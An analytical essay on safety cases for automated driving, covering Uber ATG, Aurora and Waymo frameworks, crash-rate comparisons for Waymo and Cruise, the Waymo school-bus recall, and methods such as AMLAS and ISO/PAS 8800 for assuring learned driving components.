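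Government agencies are starting to read safety cases. One is California's DMV, whose 2026 rules also opened the state to heavy automated trucks. Engineers are combining standards to build these cases. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) pairs UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a newer international standard, because older automotive standards do not go far enough for automated driving. UL 4600 remains voluntary.

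### How Waymo's approach differs

Waymo began by releasing an account of its safety methods in October 2020, together with data from its driving on public roads in Arizona. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) called this a first for a fully autonomous commercial service. Readers could compare what the company said about safety with what had happened on the road, which they cannot do with ATG's and Aurora's lists of claims.

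Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) introduced the company's approach to building a safety case. Waymo divides hazards into those that come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company runs the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each. For driving behaviour, it considers how severe a crash could be, whether its car started the conflict or responded to it, and whether the system was fully working. It applies some criteria to single events and others to the whole fleet. It also reviews the credibility of its case by checking how far the evidence supports each claim.

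Readers can learn more from Uber ATG's framework than from Aurora's about how a company might decide that a risk is acceptable. Aurora's is better for checking coverage, because readers can check its list for missing subjects. Neither company has published a complete safety case with its evidence, and each company judges its own safety case.

### Is a framework more than a statement of intent?

Thomas's criticism of ATG's framework also applies to Aurora's. A list of goals shows what a company means to prove, but a careless company could easily copy the whole list. ATG even invited companies to do so in its licence. The claims use words like "appropriate" and contain no figures, so a company can also declare them met on weak evidence without contradicting anything it has published.

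Still, a public statement of intent has some value because it gives outsiders something to hold the company to. A regulator could ask Aurora for the evidence behind G1.4.1.10.2, and Aurora could hardly call the request unreasonable. By contrast, NHTSA had to work out its own questions when it wrote to Cruise after the dragging. An Aurora employee in Robbie Miller's position could also point to a published claim and say that it was no longer true.

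Another contributor to the mailing list discussion criticized the phrase "public roads" in the top claim, arguing that a framework has little meaning unless the developer states the environment it assumes. Aurora has largely met this objection by writing separate cases for particular routes and vehicles. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) raises a harder problem. The usual definition of a safety case refers to "a given operating environment", but roads change and nobody can describe them completely. A case that was sound for Dallas to Houston in May may be incomplete by September if a contractor has set up an unfamiliar type of barrier.

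Aurora addresses this with safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in operation. It publicly claims to measure and analyse them, and its 2025 report has a section on them. The most useful addition would be a limit for each indicator, set in advance, with a commitment to stop driving when the trucks exceed it. Aurora could do this without revealing its designs. It could also do what Thomas asked of ATG in 2019 and publish one difficult branch of its safety case in full, down to the test results. Behaviour after a collision would be a good choice, since the public version of that claim is a single sentence.

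## Can a fleet be safer than human drivers and still be unacceptable?

Aurora and Uber ATG each set out to show that their vehicles were acceptably safe, but neither published a figure for acceptable safety. The usual criterion is positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that Waymo and Cruise both made it their main criterion in public statements about safety. A German government ethics commission included the idea in a 2017 report alongside other restrictions, but the industry typically cites only positive risk balance.

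A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptable in some respect, because it may have a dangerous fault that the developer could repair. Waymo is a current test case, because its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do but have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument from positive risk balance runs:

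1. Society already allows human driving, with the harm it causes.
2. The fleet causes less harm per mile than human drivers would on the same roads.
3. The fleet's miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven.
4. A change that reduces total harm is acceptable, whoever suffers the remaining harm and however it comes about.
5. The fleet is therefore acceptable.

The claims about harm per mile and replaced miles are factual. Most critics object to the claim about total harm, which is a moral one.

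Developers also have to decide which harms to count and which human drivers to compare with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually define "safer than human drivers" as a lower death rate. It argues that a credible target should reflect the operational design domain (ODD) and whether pedestrians and cyclists face more risk than before. A developer could also set a stricter standard by comparing only with sober drivers.

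The best case for accepting a modest improvement comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. They modelled road deaths if automated cars were released once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and if release waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all the conditions they tried, and over 30 years in all of them. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars a clear case of the perfect being the enemy of the good. During the wait, people keep dying at the rate they do with human drivers, and the safer cars that arrive later have to save enough extra lives to make up for those deaths.

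eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes a similar argument from the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin. Researchers sometimes stop a medical trial early because the treatment is working so well, and Slotkin thinks Waymo's results call for the same urgency.

Both arguments are persuasive against banning a safer fleet, but they are weaker as a defence of any particular fault in it. Similarly, a drug company whose medicine saves lives still has to withdraw a contaminated batch.

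### Cruise's comparison with ride-hail drivers

In 2023 Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) produced the human benchmark with GM and Virginia Tech, using 5.6 million miles driven over two years. UMTRI (2023) explained that national datasets contain only crashes reported to the police, so they cannot give a fair rate for slow, dense city traffic. The study covered only the conditions in which Cruise first planned to operate, which excluded some faster roads.

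By Cruise's account, the human drivers had a collision at least once every 20,000 miles. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gives the company's estimates for its own cars:

- 65 per cent fewer collisions of any kind
- 94 per cent fewer in which the Cruise car was the primary contributor
- 74 per cent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury

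The benchmark was an improvement on national averages because it covered the same city and the same kind of work and included minor bumps. But the second and third results depend on judgements about who contributed most to a crash and whether it might have injured someone. A crash like the one in October 2023 could count in Cruise's favour on primary contribution because a human driver hit the pedestrian first, even though the robotaxi then dragged her.

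Researchers who used other records got a much less flattering result. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

| Driving | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139.0 million | 15.5 |
| Human ride-hail drivers, larger dataset from Cruise's reports | 5.4 million | 36.2 |
| Human ride-hail drivers, smaller dataset from Cruise's reports | 0.4 million | 50.5 |
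| Waymo, driverless pilot | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.5 million | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless deployment | 0.3 million | 63.9 |

Cruise's two rates correspond to 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 44 to 81 crashes per million miles. That range includes the higher of the two ride-hail rates but not the lower, and it is far above Uber's. The Uber figure is probably too low, since human drivers have little reason to report a scraped bumper. Even so, the Cruise fleet looks either about as safe as a human driver or four times worse, depending on the benchmark, and it doesn't look 65 per cent safer on any of them.

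Cruise's million miles were also too few to measure serious harm. On Waymo's later benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone per million miles, so an average driver covering that distance would most likely have had none.

### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Deaths are what people care about most and are the hardest outcome to measure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Take 1.26 as a working figure. Over 5 million miles, about what Cruise drove without a human aboard, human drivers would average

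5,000,000 × 1.26 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.06 deaths.

Ordinary drivers would have a 94 per cent chance (e^−0.063) of killing nobody over 5 million miles. A record without deaths over that distance is therefore to be expected even from drivers several times as dangerous.

To show a lower death rate with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet needs a record that human drivers would match less than 5 per cent of the time. With no deaths at all, this requires

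e^(−1.26 × miles / 100,000,000) ≤ 0.05,

which gives about 238 million miles. One death raises the requirement to about 376 million miles, and two raise it to 500 million.

RAND's policy would release cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, but a fleet that much safer would need to drive roughly 20 billion miles before its death count could show the difference. A regulator following the policy would have to rely on less serious crashes, simulation and the safety case instead. The policy may well save lives, but only if the regulator is right that the cars are 10 per cent safer, which the model assumes.

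By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, which is past the 238 million mark. At the national rate, human drivers would have averaged 3.4 deaths over that distance. But Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes motorways and country roads.

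A fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the right comparison is the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. Using the number of crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is, because a typical crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100.

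### Waymo's record

Waymo's most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's rate of these collisions was 96 per cent lower for those that injured someone (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent lower for those that set off an airbag (76 to 98). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

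Waymo has since applied the same methods to nearly five times the distance. The table uses its counts to June 2026. The intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human benchmark were exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
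| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
| Airbag, head-on crash | 13 | 9 | 31% | 68% fewer to 31% more |

The human figure for injuries includes an adjustment for unreported crashes. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The human figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such adjustment, which, if anything, makes human drivers look safer than they are.

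An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reaches a similar conclusion. IIHS kept only the crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

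The weak point of the IIHS study is its reliance on the researchers' judgement that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes were serious enough to count. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to the same type of crash and got 27 per cent. If that difference held for Waymo alone, the 68 per cent reduction would shrink to about 60 per cent. Jang also found that companies' written accounts often omit details. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the federal form named a police agency, the account did not mention the police and the model rated the crash too minor to report.

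Another criticism is that robotaxis are often empty, so their crashes have fewer occupants to injure. Jang found nobody aboard in 52 per cent of driverless crashes, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injuries have. This is a good reply, and the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists also supports it.

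Empty driving is a bigger problem for the claim that the fleet replaces human-driven miles. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold is too low if every ride replaces a human-driven one, because Waymo could then drive more than five miles for each mile replaced and still reduce crashes. If the riders would otherwise have taken a train, the threshold is too high, since Waymo's cars add risk from the first mile.

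On city streets in the areas where it operates, Waymo's fleet is involved less often than the average human driver in crashes that cause an injury, cause a serious injury or set off an airbag. It also injures pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists less often. Neither chance nor the known flaws in the data can plausibly explain differences this large.

It is still unsettled whether the cars have fewer fatal or head-on crashes than human drivers, or whether they are safer on motorways. It is also unsettled how they compare with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Other developers can't claim the same result, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

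### What an average leaves out

Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept lower total harm as one of several requirements but object to treating it as sufficient.

The first objection is that a fleet can reduce total deaths while putting pedestrians at greater risk. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people in a city, 20 of them pedestrians, and an automated fleet would kill 50, 40 of them pedestrians. The fleet would save 50 lives but double the danger to pedestrians, many of whom never ride in the cars. A defender can reply that most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, but this is less true of children and of people too poor to take taxis.

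Waymo's figures show the opposite pattern, with a larger reduction in pedestrian injuries than in injuries overall, so the objection does not apply to its fleet as a whole. It is still a reason to publish results for smaller groups, because the pedestrian total does not separate children from adults. Koopman and Widen also point to San Francisco's Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district where 11 of the fire department's 74 reported robotaxi incidents took place. The district is one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, so some concentration is unsurprising. Most of those incidents involved no crash, so they would not appear in crash statistics.

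A second objection is that a safer fleet may still violate basic duties. One company programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, and had to recall it. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall. They think most people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the company had automated a breach of traffic law. A defender of positive risk balance could fairly answer that the law should then change. But a legislature should make that decision, since it can consider everyone at the intersection, including people the software fails to detect.

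In a negligence case, too, a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care on the occasion in question, not how safely they drive on average. Someone with 30 years of clean driving who runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian is still liable, and a company could hardly answer an injured person's claim by citing its fleet statistics. But liability determines who pays, and does not by itself make a fleet unacceptable. A company can compensate the people it injures and still run a service that a city is right to want.

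The most serious objection is about known defects. Koopman and Widen note that when NHTSA decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect, it has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces harm overall. This makes sense because once a developer knows about a fault and can repair it, the relevant comparison is with the same fleet without the fault, rather than with human drivers. The developer could have prevented every injury the fault causes after that point. RAND's argument does not conflict with this, because repairing software rarely means keeping the cars off the road for years.

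Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One could be positive risk balance, while others could limit how much risk a particular group faces or forbid certain behaviour. Developers would also have to account for patterns of harm, even if each event were minor.

Koopman and Widen say the constraints come from "stakeholders" but do not explain whose demands count or what to do when two constraints conflict. A constraint can also lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer fleet off the road. They call their definitions the start of a discussion, and for now the definitions are more useful for finding what a safety case has left out than for deciding whether a fleet should operate.

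### The school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, but some then drove on too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains the cause. The software had a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and move the car out of the way. As with the Cruise pullover, a feature meant to avoid obstructing traffic made a car move when it should have stayed still.

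| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case; the car slows to 5 mph, then continues past the stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected vehicles |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 cases listed by Austin's school district |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
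| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin after a remote assistant's error |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and of no collisions. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the November update had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But at least five of the Austin cases came after Waymo said it had issued an update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

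The January case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Waymo may have repaired the original fault and still not have met the duty, because meeting it also depended on a person more than a thousand miles away. A safer design would keep the car stopped whenever its own sensors detected a stop arm, whatever the agent answered.

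Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the November query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after the fix. It mentions 19 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta. Austin had already listed 19 by 24 November 2025, so NHTSA must be counting others that the article does not itemise. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of the period and a citation requires someone to record the offence.

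### Testing both sides on the buses

A defender of positive risk balance can point out that nobody was hurt in these cases. On 12 January, five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car waited. Over its whole record, Waymo's fleet has had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

Those facts are limited evidence about the school bus passes. Even with no collision in 25 illegal passes, the chance of hitting a child on each pass could be as high as 11 per cent. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met, which the company has not published.

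Fleet averages could not have revealed the fault. The faulty software was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles at NHTSA's estimate of two million miles a week. Waymo would normally have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, and a few near misses beside school buses would not change that number. Waymo also pools results from all its software releases, so years of good driving can mask a release that makes the cars worse in one situation.

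The two views differ mainly on what Waymo should have done in late November. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA asked by email whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said Waymo refused.

A rough calculation shows why the refusal was not absurd. Suppose Waymo drives 300,000 miles a week in Austin, a fifth of them at school times, and human drivers would take over those 60,000 miles during a pause. On Waymo's figures for the city, human drivers have 2.73 more injury crashes per million miles, so a pause would cause about one extra injury crash every six weeks and one extra serious-injury crash every two years. Suppose the pause also prevented one and a half illegal passes a week. It would then reduce serious injuries only if more than about one in 150 of those passes would have seriously hurt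 a child. The risk might be lower than that because the cars could still detect and brake for pedestrians as they passed a bus, but 25 passes are far too few to tell.

Waymo could defend its decision to keep driving on total harm alone, but not leaving the fault in place, because it could have addressed the fault without stopping the whole service. It could have made every car wait until the bus had pulled in its stop arm, or kept its cars off streets with bus stops for an hour each morning and afternoon. Either would have delayed riders by a few minutes and protected the children while keeping the benefit that Waymo's statistics show. Koopman and Widen's constraints are most convincing in cases like this one, where meeting the duty takes away almost no safety elsewhere.

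A separate case will test the negligence argument. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo's 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes is good evidence about its fleet, but it does not show whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly outside that school.

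## What must the argument show when the driving system is learned?

When a driving system learns its behaviour from data, nobody can check its rules by reading them, so the developer has to use data, tests and monitoring to show that it drives safely. But better learned components would not have been enough in Tempe or San Francisco, because in both cases rules and limits chosen by engineers turned perception errors into harm. A safety argument that covered only the neural networks would miss much of what went wrong.

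### Sorting the failures

ATG did not publish which parts of its software were learned, and much of Cruise's design remains redacted, so the table relies partly on common engineering practice.

| Failure | Where it lay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ATG's labels for Herzberg kept changing | Learned classifier | A wrong name for an object the car was still detecting |
| The software dropped an object's history when its label changed | Interface between classification and prediction | No record of her walking sideways |
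| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no goal, and "other" objects counted as stationary | Hand-written logic | Poor predictions even with a correct label |
| The car held back emergency braking | Hand-written logic | An impact at 39 mph |
| Cruise's software lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her | Learned perception | Very late braking |
| The planner ignored possible collisions between other road users | Planning logic | The car kept speeding up |
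| The collision detector relied on a poor track of her position | Interface between perception and collision response | A frontal impact recorded as a side impact |
| The car pulled over after a side impact | Hand-written logic | The dragging |

Interface failures are easy to miss because each team can meet its own requirements while the combined system still fails. Engineers can look for them by deliberately adding errors to one stage's output before passing it to the next. If ATG had replayed a recorded crossing with the object's label switching every half second, it could have seen the path prediction fail without waiting for the classifier to make that mistake.

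Hand-written logic can also limit the effects of a learned component's errors, as Cruise's did by treating every unidentified object as a possible person. ATG's rule about tracking history made the effects of such errors worse.

### Why learned components strain the argument

Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the requirements engineers can write down. "Identify pedestrians" might become a requirement to draw a box around each person that is at most 10 per cent too large. Experts can review such a requirement. They can also simulate a hypothetical component that only just meets it and see whether the car still crashes, though only in situations that someone has included in the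 simulation. A detector that found Herzberg in every frame but kept reclassifying her would have met a detection requirement but failed this test.

Rare situations barely affect average results. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the full safety case for the learned component in SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system. Its detector missed the pedestrian in 0.18 per cent of the verification images that showed one within 50 metres. It missed 16 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view, but these images made up only 0.5 per cent of the data. Breaking down the results by category exposes such a weakness if someone has thought of the category and collected examples. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so its tests would not have included a woman lying in the road.

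A network's confidence score can also be misleading. SMIRK's developers accepted detections that scored above 0.448, a threshold they chose because it kept false positives to 0.1 per cent of validation images. With new figures and objects from the same simulator, the false-positive rate within 80 metres was 0.42 per cent in internal tests and 0.21 per cent in the final ones. Developers can compare scores with outcomes on fresh data and add a detector for unfamiliar images, but the network could still be wrong with high confidence on an image that looks familiar.

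Retraining can make a model better on average but worse in particular cases. Suppose the old model misses the person in 100 of 10,000 recorded crossings and the new one misses the person in 80. The new model may still miss 40 people whom the old one detected. Comparing the models case by case would reveal these new misses, but only in the recorded crossings. Waymo's school bus failures followed a release that changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour.

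### ISO 21448 and hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls its subject "safety of the intended functionality", usually shortened to SOTIF. Tempe falls within it, since ATG's software reported no fault. The process, as Borg and colleagues describe it, is a loop:

1. Engineers specify the function and analyse what harm it could cause.
2. For each unacceptable risk, they look for triggering conditions, such as a person pushing a bicycle at night.
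3. If the system would respond badly, they change the function or restrict its use, then repeat the analysis.
4. They test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about.
5. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any they find to the list.
6. They estimate the risk from scenarios still undiscovered and decide whether it is small enough.

A statistical rule named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next hazardous event will be of a new type. The estimate is the share of events so far whose type has occurred only once. If a team has logged 60 hazardous events and 12 were the only ones of their type, the chance is about 12/60, or 20 per cent, and the team has plainly not finished looking. However, the rule assumes that conditions stay the same and that engineers recognise a hazardous event when they see one. Cruise regarded pulling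 over as a safety measure, so it might not have logged earlier pullovers as hazardous.

SOTIF also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which should include a safety operator looking at a phone. It leaves out deliberate attacks. Each developer still has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that there is enough of it.

### One pedestrian claim through AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, gives more detailed instructions for that evidence. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument. The table traces the claim that SMIRK recognises a pedestrian on a collision course.

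| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking, and made the recognition component responsible for avoiding both |
| Requirements | Required recognition when radar showed less than 4 seconds to a collision, with at most 7 per cent of images missed within 50 metres |
| Data | Simulated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios with eight human figures, and 100 with objects such as cones; used different figures for training, internal tests and final verification |
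| Learning | Trained a standard image-recognition network, plus an anomaly detector to reject images unlike the training data |
| Verification | Had engineers who had not developed the model test it on unfamiliar figures; with the anomaly detector, it missed 3.2 per cent of images within 50 metres |
| Deployment | Ran the whole system in 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios and 13 with objects, then again with small random changes |

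The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. It published enough detail for outsiders to check this, and parts of the conclusion are poorly supported.

The anomaly detector cut the number of images with false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved one figure, a male construction worker. No construction worker appeared in the training data, so the detector may have rejected him because his clothing was unfamiliar. If he appeared in about a third of the images within 50 metres, the system missed him in 8 or 9 per cent of them, although its average was within the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues checked children separately as the most difficult group, but within 50 metres the system did much worse with the construction worker.

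A hand-written rule could make these errors worse. Once the anomaly detector had rejected an object, SMIRK kept rejecting it in every later image. One mistaken rejection could therefore make the braking system ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

Another requirement allowed two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences, but the results table used a limit of 3 per cent. The measured rate was 2.3 per cent, so SMIRK met the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement.

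In the only scenario where someone ran straight toward the car, the person started 20 metres away and the car was travelling at 16 metres per second (36 mph). SMIRK triggered the brakes, but the car still hit the person at 15.99 metres per second. Steady braking at 7 metres per second squared from that distance would have cut the speed to about 6 metres per second. The paper does not explain the difference, and the test counted as a pass because SMIRK only had to start braking.

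SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and its developers say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is an empty country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. Even so, AMLAS required 34 pieces of documentation. A robotaxi would need arguments of this kind for many components, and another for how they work together. AMLAS starts from the requirements for the whole vehicle, so using it would not by itself have led Cruise to question the pullover.

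### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

The 2024 specification ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a developer first works out which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new document. The learned parts then follow their own development cycle, with safety requirements assigned to them.

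*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended sources for those requirements, including the range of inputs the system may receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. Under this approach, if ATG's engineers had noticed an object's label changing during road driving, they would have written a requirement for stable labels and tested the system against it.

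ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus from program code to data and tools. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the specification assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component, and argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems.

SMIRK's limit allows it to miss a person in 7 per cent of images. These misses tend to cluster, because the person's clothes and the light stay the same from one image to the next. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in all ten images the camera takes in a second would be 0.07^10, or about three in a trillion. In the worst case, a 7 per cent miss rate could mean that the system never detects one person in 14. The developer therefore needs a target for repeated misses of the same person as well as one for single images.

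### An indicator that could have given a warning in Tempe

ATG's predictions depended on an unstated claim that a person keeps the same label as the car approaches, but Herzberg's label changed at least seven times in four seconds. To check that claim in operation, a safety performance indicator could count the objects on or near the road whose label changes at least three times in three seconds, per 1,000 objects tracked. ATG could have set a limit, such as one per 1,000, and restricted its cars to lower speeds if the count exceeded it.

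To prevent the crash, the indicator would have needed earlier cases, and there were probably plenty. The NTSB obtained a one-day count of 66 pedestrians on about 500 feet of Mill Avenue near the crash site, although an event nearby probably raised the number. Suppose that only a tenth of them crossed the road. A crossing takes about 11 seconds and a car can detect someone about 6 seconds ahead, so a car would meet a crossing pedestrian if their timing fell within a window of about 17 seconds. Over the fleet's 50,000 laps, that gives

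50,000 × 6.6 × 17 / 86,400 ≈ 65 encounters.

This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since traffic varies through the day and the software changed over time. But if one encounter in ten had produced labels as unstable as those the system gave Herzberg, ATG would have had six or seven warnings on this stretch of road alone.

The indicator takes little work to use because nobody has to mark the correct label on each recording. It would not catch a label that is wrong but stable, like the "bicycle" label that ATG's system kept on Herzberg for a full second. ATG could have caught the wrong prediction that accompanied this label by comparing each predicted position with where the object was a second later.

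### When one network does the driving

An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a planned path or driving commands within one trained network. This removes some of the hand-written connections between stages, such as the rule that erased Herzberg's tracking history. It can also remove the outputs that the methods above depend on. Without a list of detected pedestrians, engineers cannot count missed pedestrians, measure how often an object's label changes, or set a separate requirement for detection.

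Investigators would also lose evidence. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because ATG's software had recorded each label and predicted path. If the car had used an end-to-end model, the agency might have had only the sensor recordings and the car's planned path. It could have seen that the car failed to brake, but not whether the model had failed to detect Herzberg or had predicted that she would stop.

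Some models produce detected objects or written explanations alongside the driving plan. These outputs support the safety argument only if the plan depends on them. A developer can test this by removing a pedestrian from a simulated scene and checking that the list of objects and the plan both change. If the plan changes correctly but the explanation stays the same, the explanation is poor evidence of how the model chose the plan.

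Most published research on end-to-end driving supports its safety claims with better benchmark scores, not formal guarantees, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Methods for proving properties of the large networks used in these systems are much less developed. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* uses the driving model SimLingo to develop reusable argument structures. These could save developers work, but developers would still have to supply the evidence for their own model.

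Including a large language model creates further difficulties. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines whether the model's aims match what people want and whether it responds quickly enough, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete on these points. At 45 mph, a vehicle travels two metres during every extra tenth of a second of computing. The paper also separates the safety work that the model's supplier must do from the work left to the vehicle developer. A car maker that buys a model may be unable to examine its training data.

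Simulation can make up for some of the missing detail. Engineers can change a pedestrian's clothes, speed or direction while keeping everything else fixed, then see when the car starts to brake. The simulator has to respond to the car's actions, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had steered differently. It also has to produce realistic sensor data. In SMIRK's simulator, little besides the clouds varied unless the team scripted it, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature, so a model that performs well there may still fail on a real street.

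### Independent checks while driving

According to the survey, a practical end-to-end system will probably need separate mechanisms to monitor or limit the learned planner, much as Aurora's fixed rules limit its learned driving. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor called FAME for when a learned component gives a wrong output without reporting a fault. Engineers formally specify the conditions that the component's output must satisfy. The monitor checks those conditions during operation, triggers a safe state if the output violates them, and keeps a record that engineers can trace to the original safety goal.

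A simple monitor that braked for any solid object in the car's lane, whatever its label, might have prevented the Tempe crash or made it much less severe. ATG's lidar placed an object partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 27 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. But such a monitor cannot replace predicting what is about to enter the lane. Cruise's car did brake for unidentified occupied space, but by then the woman was too close.

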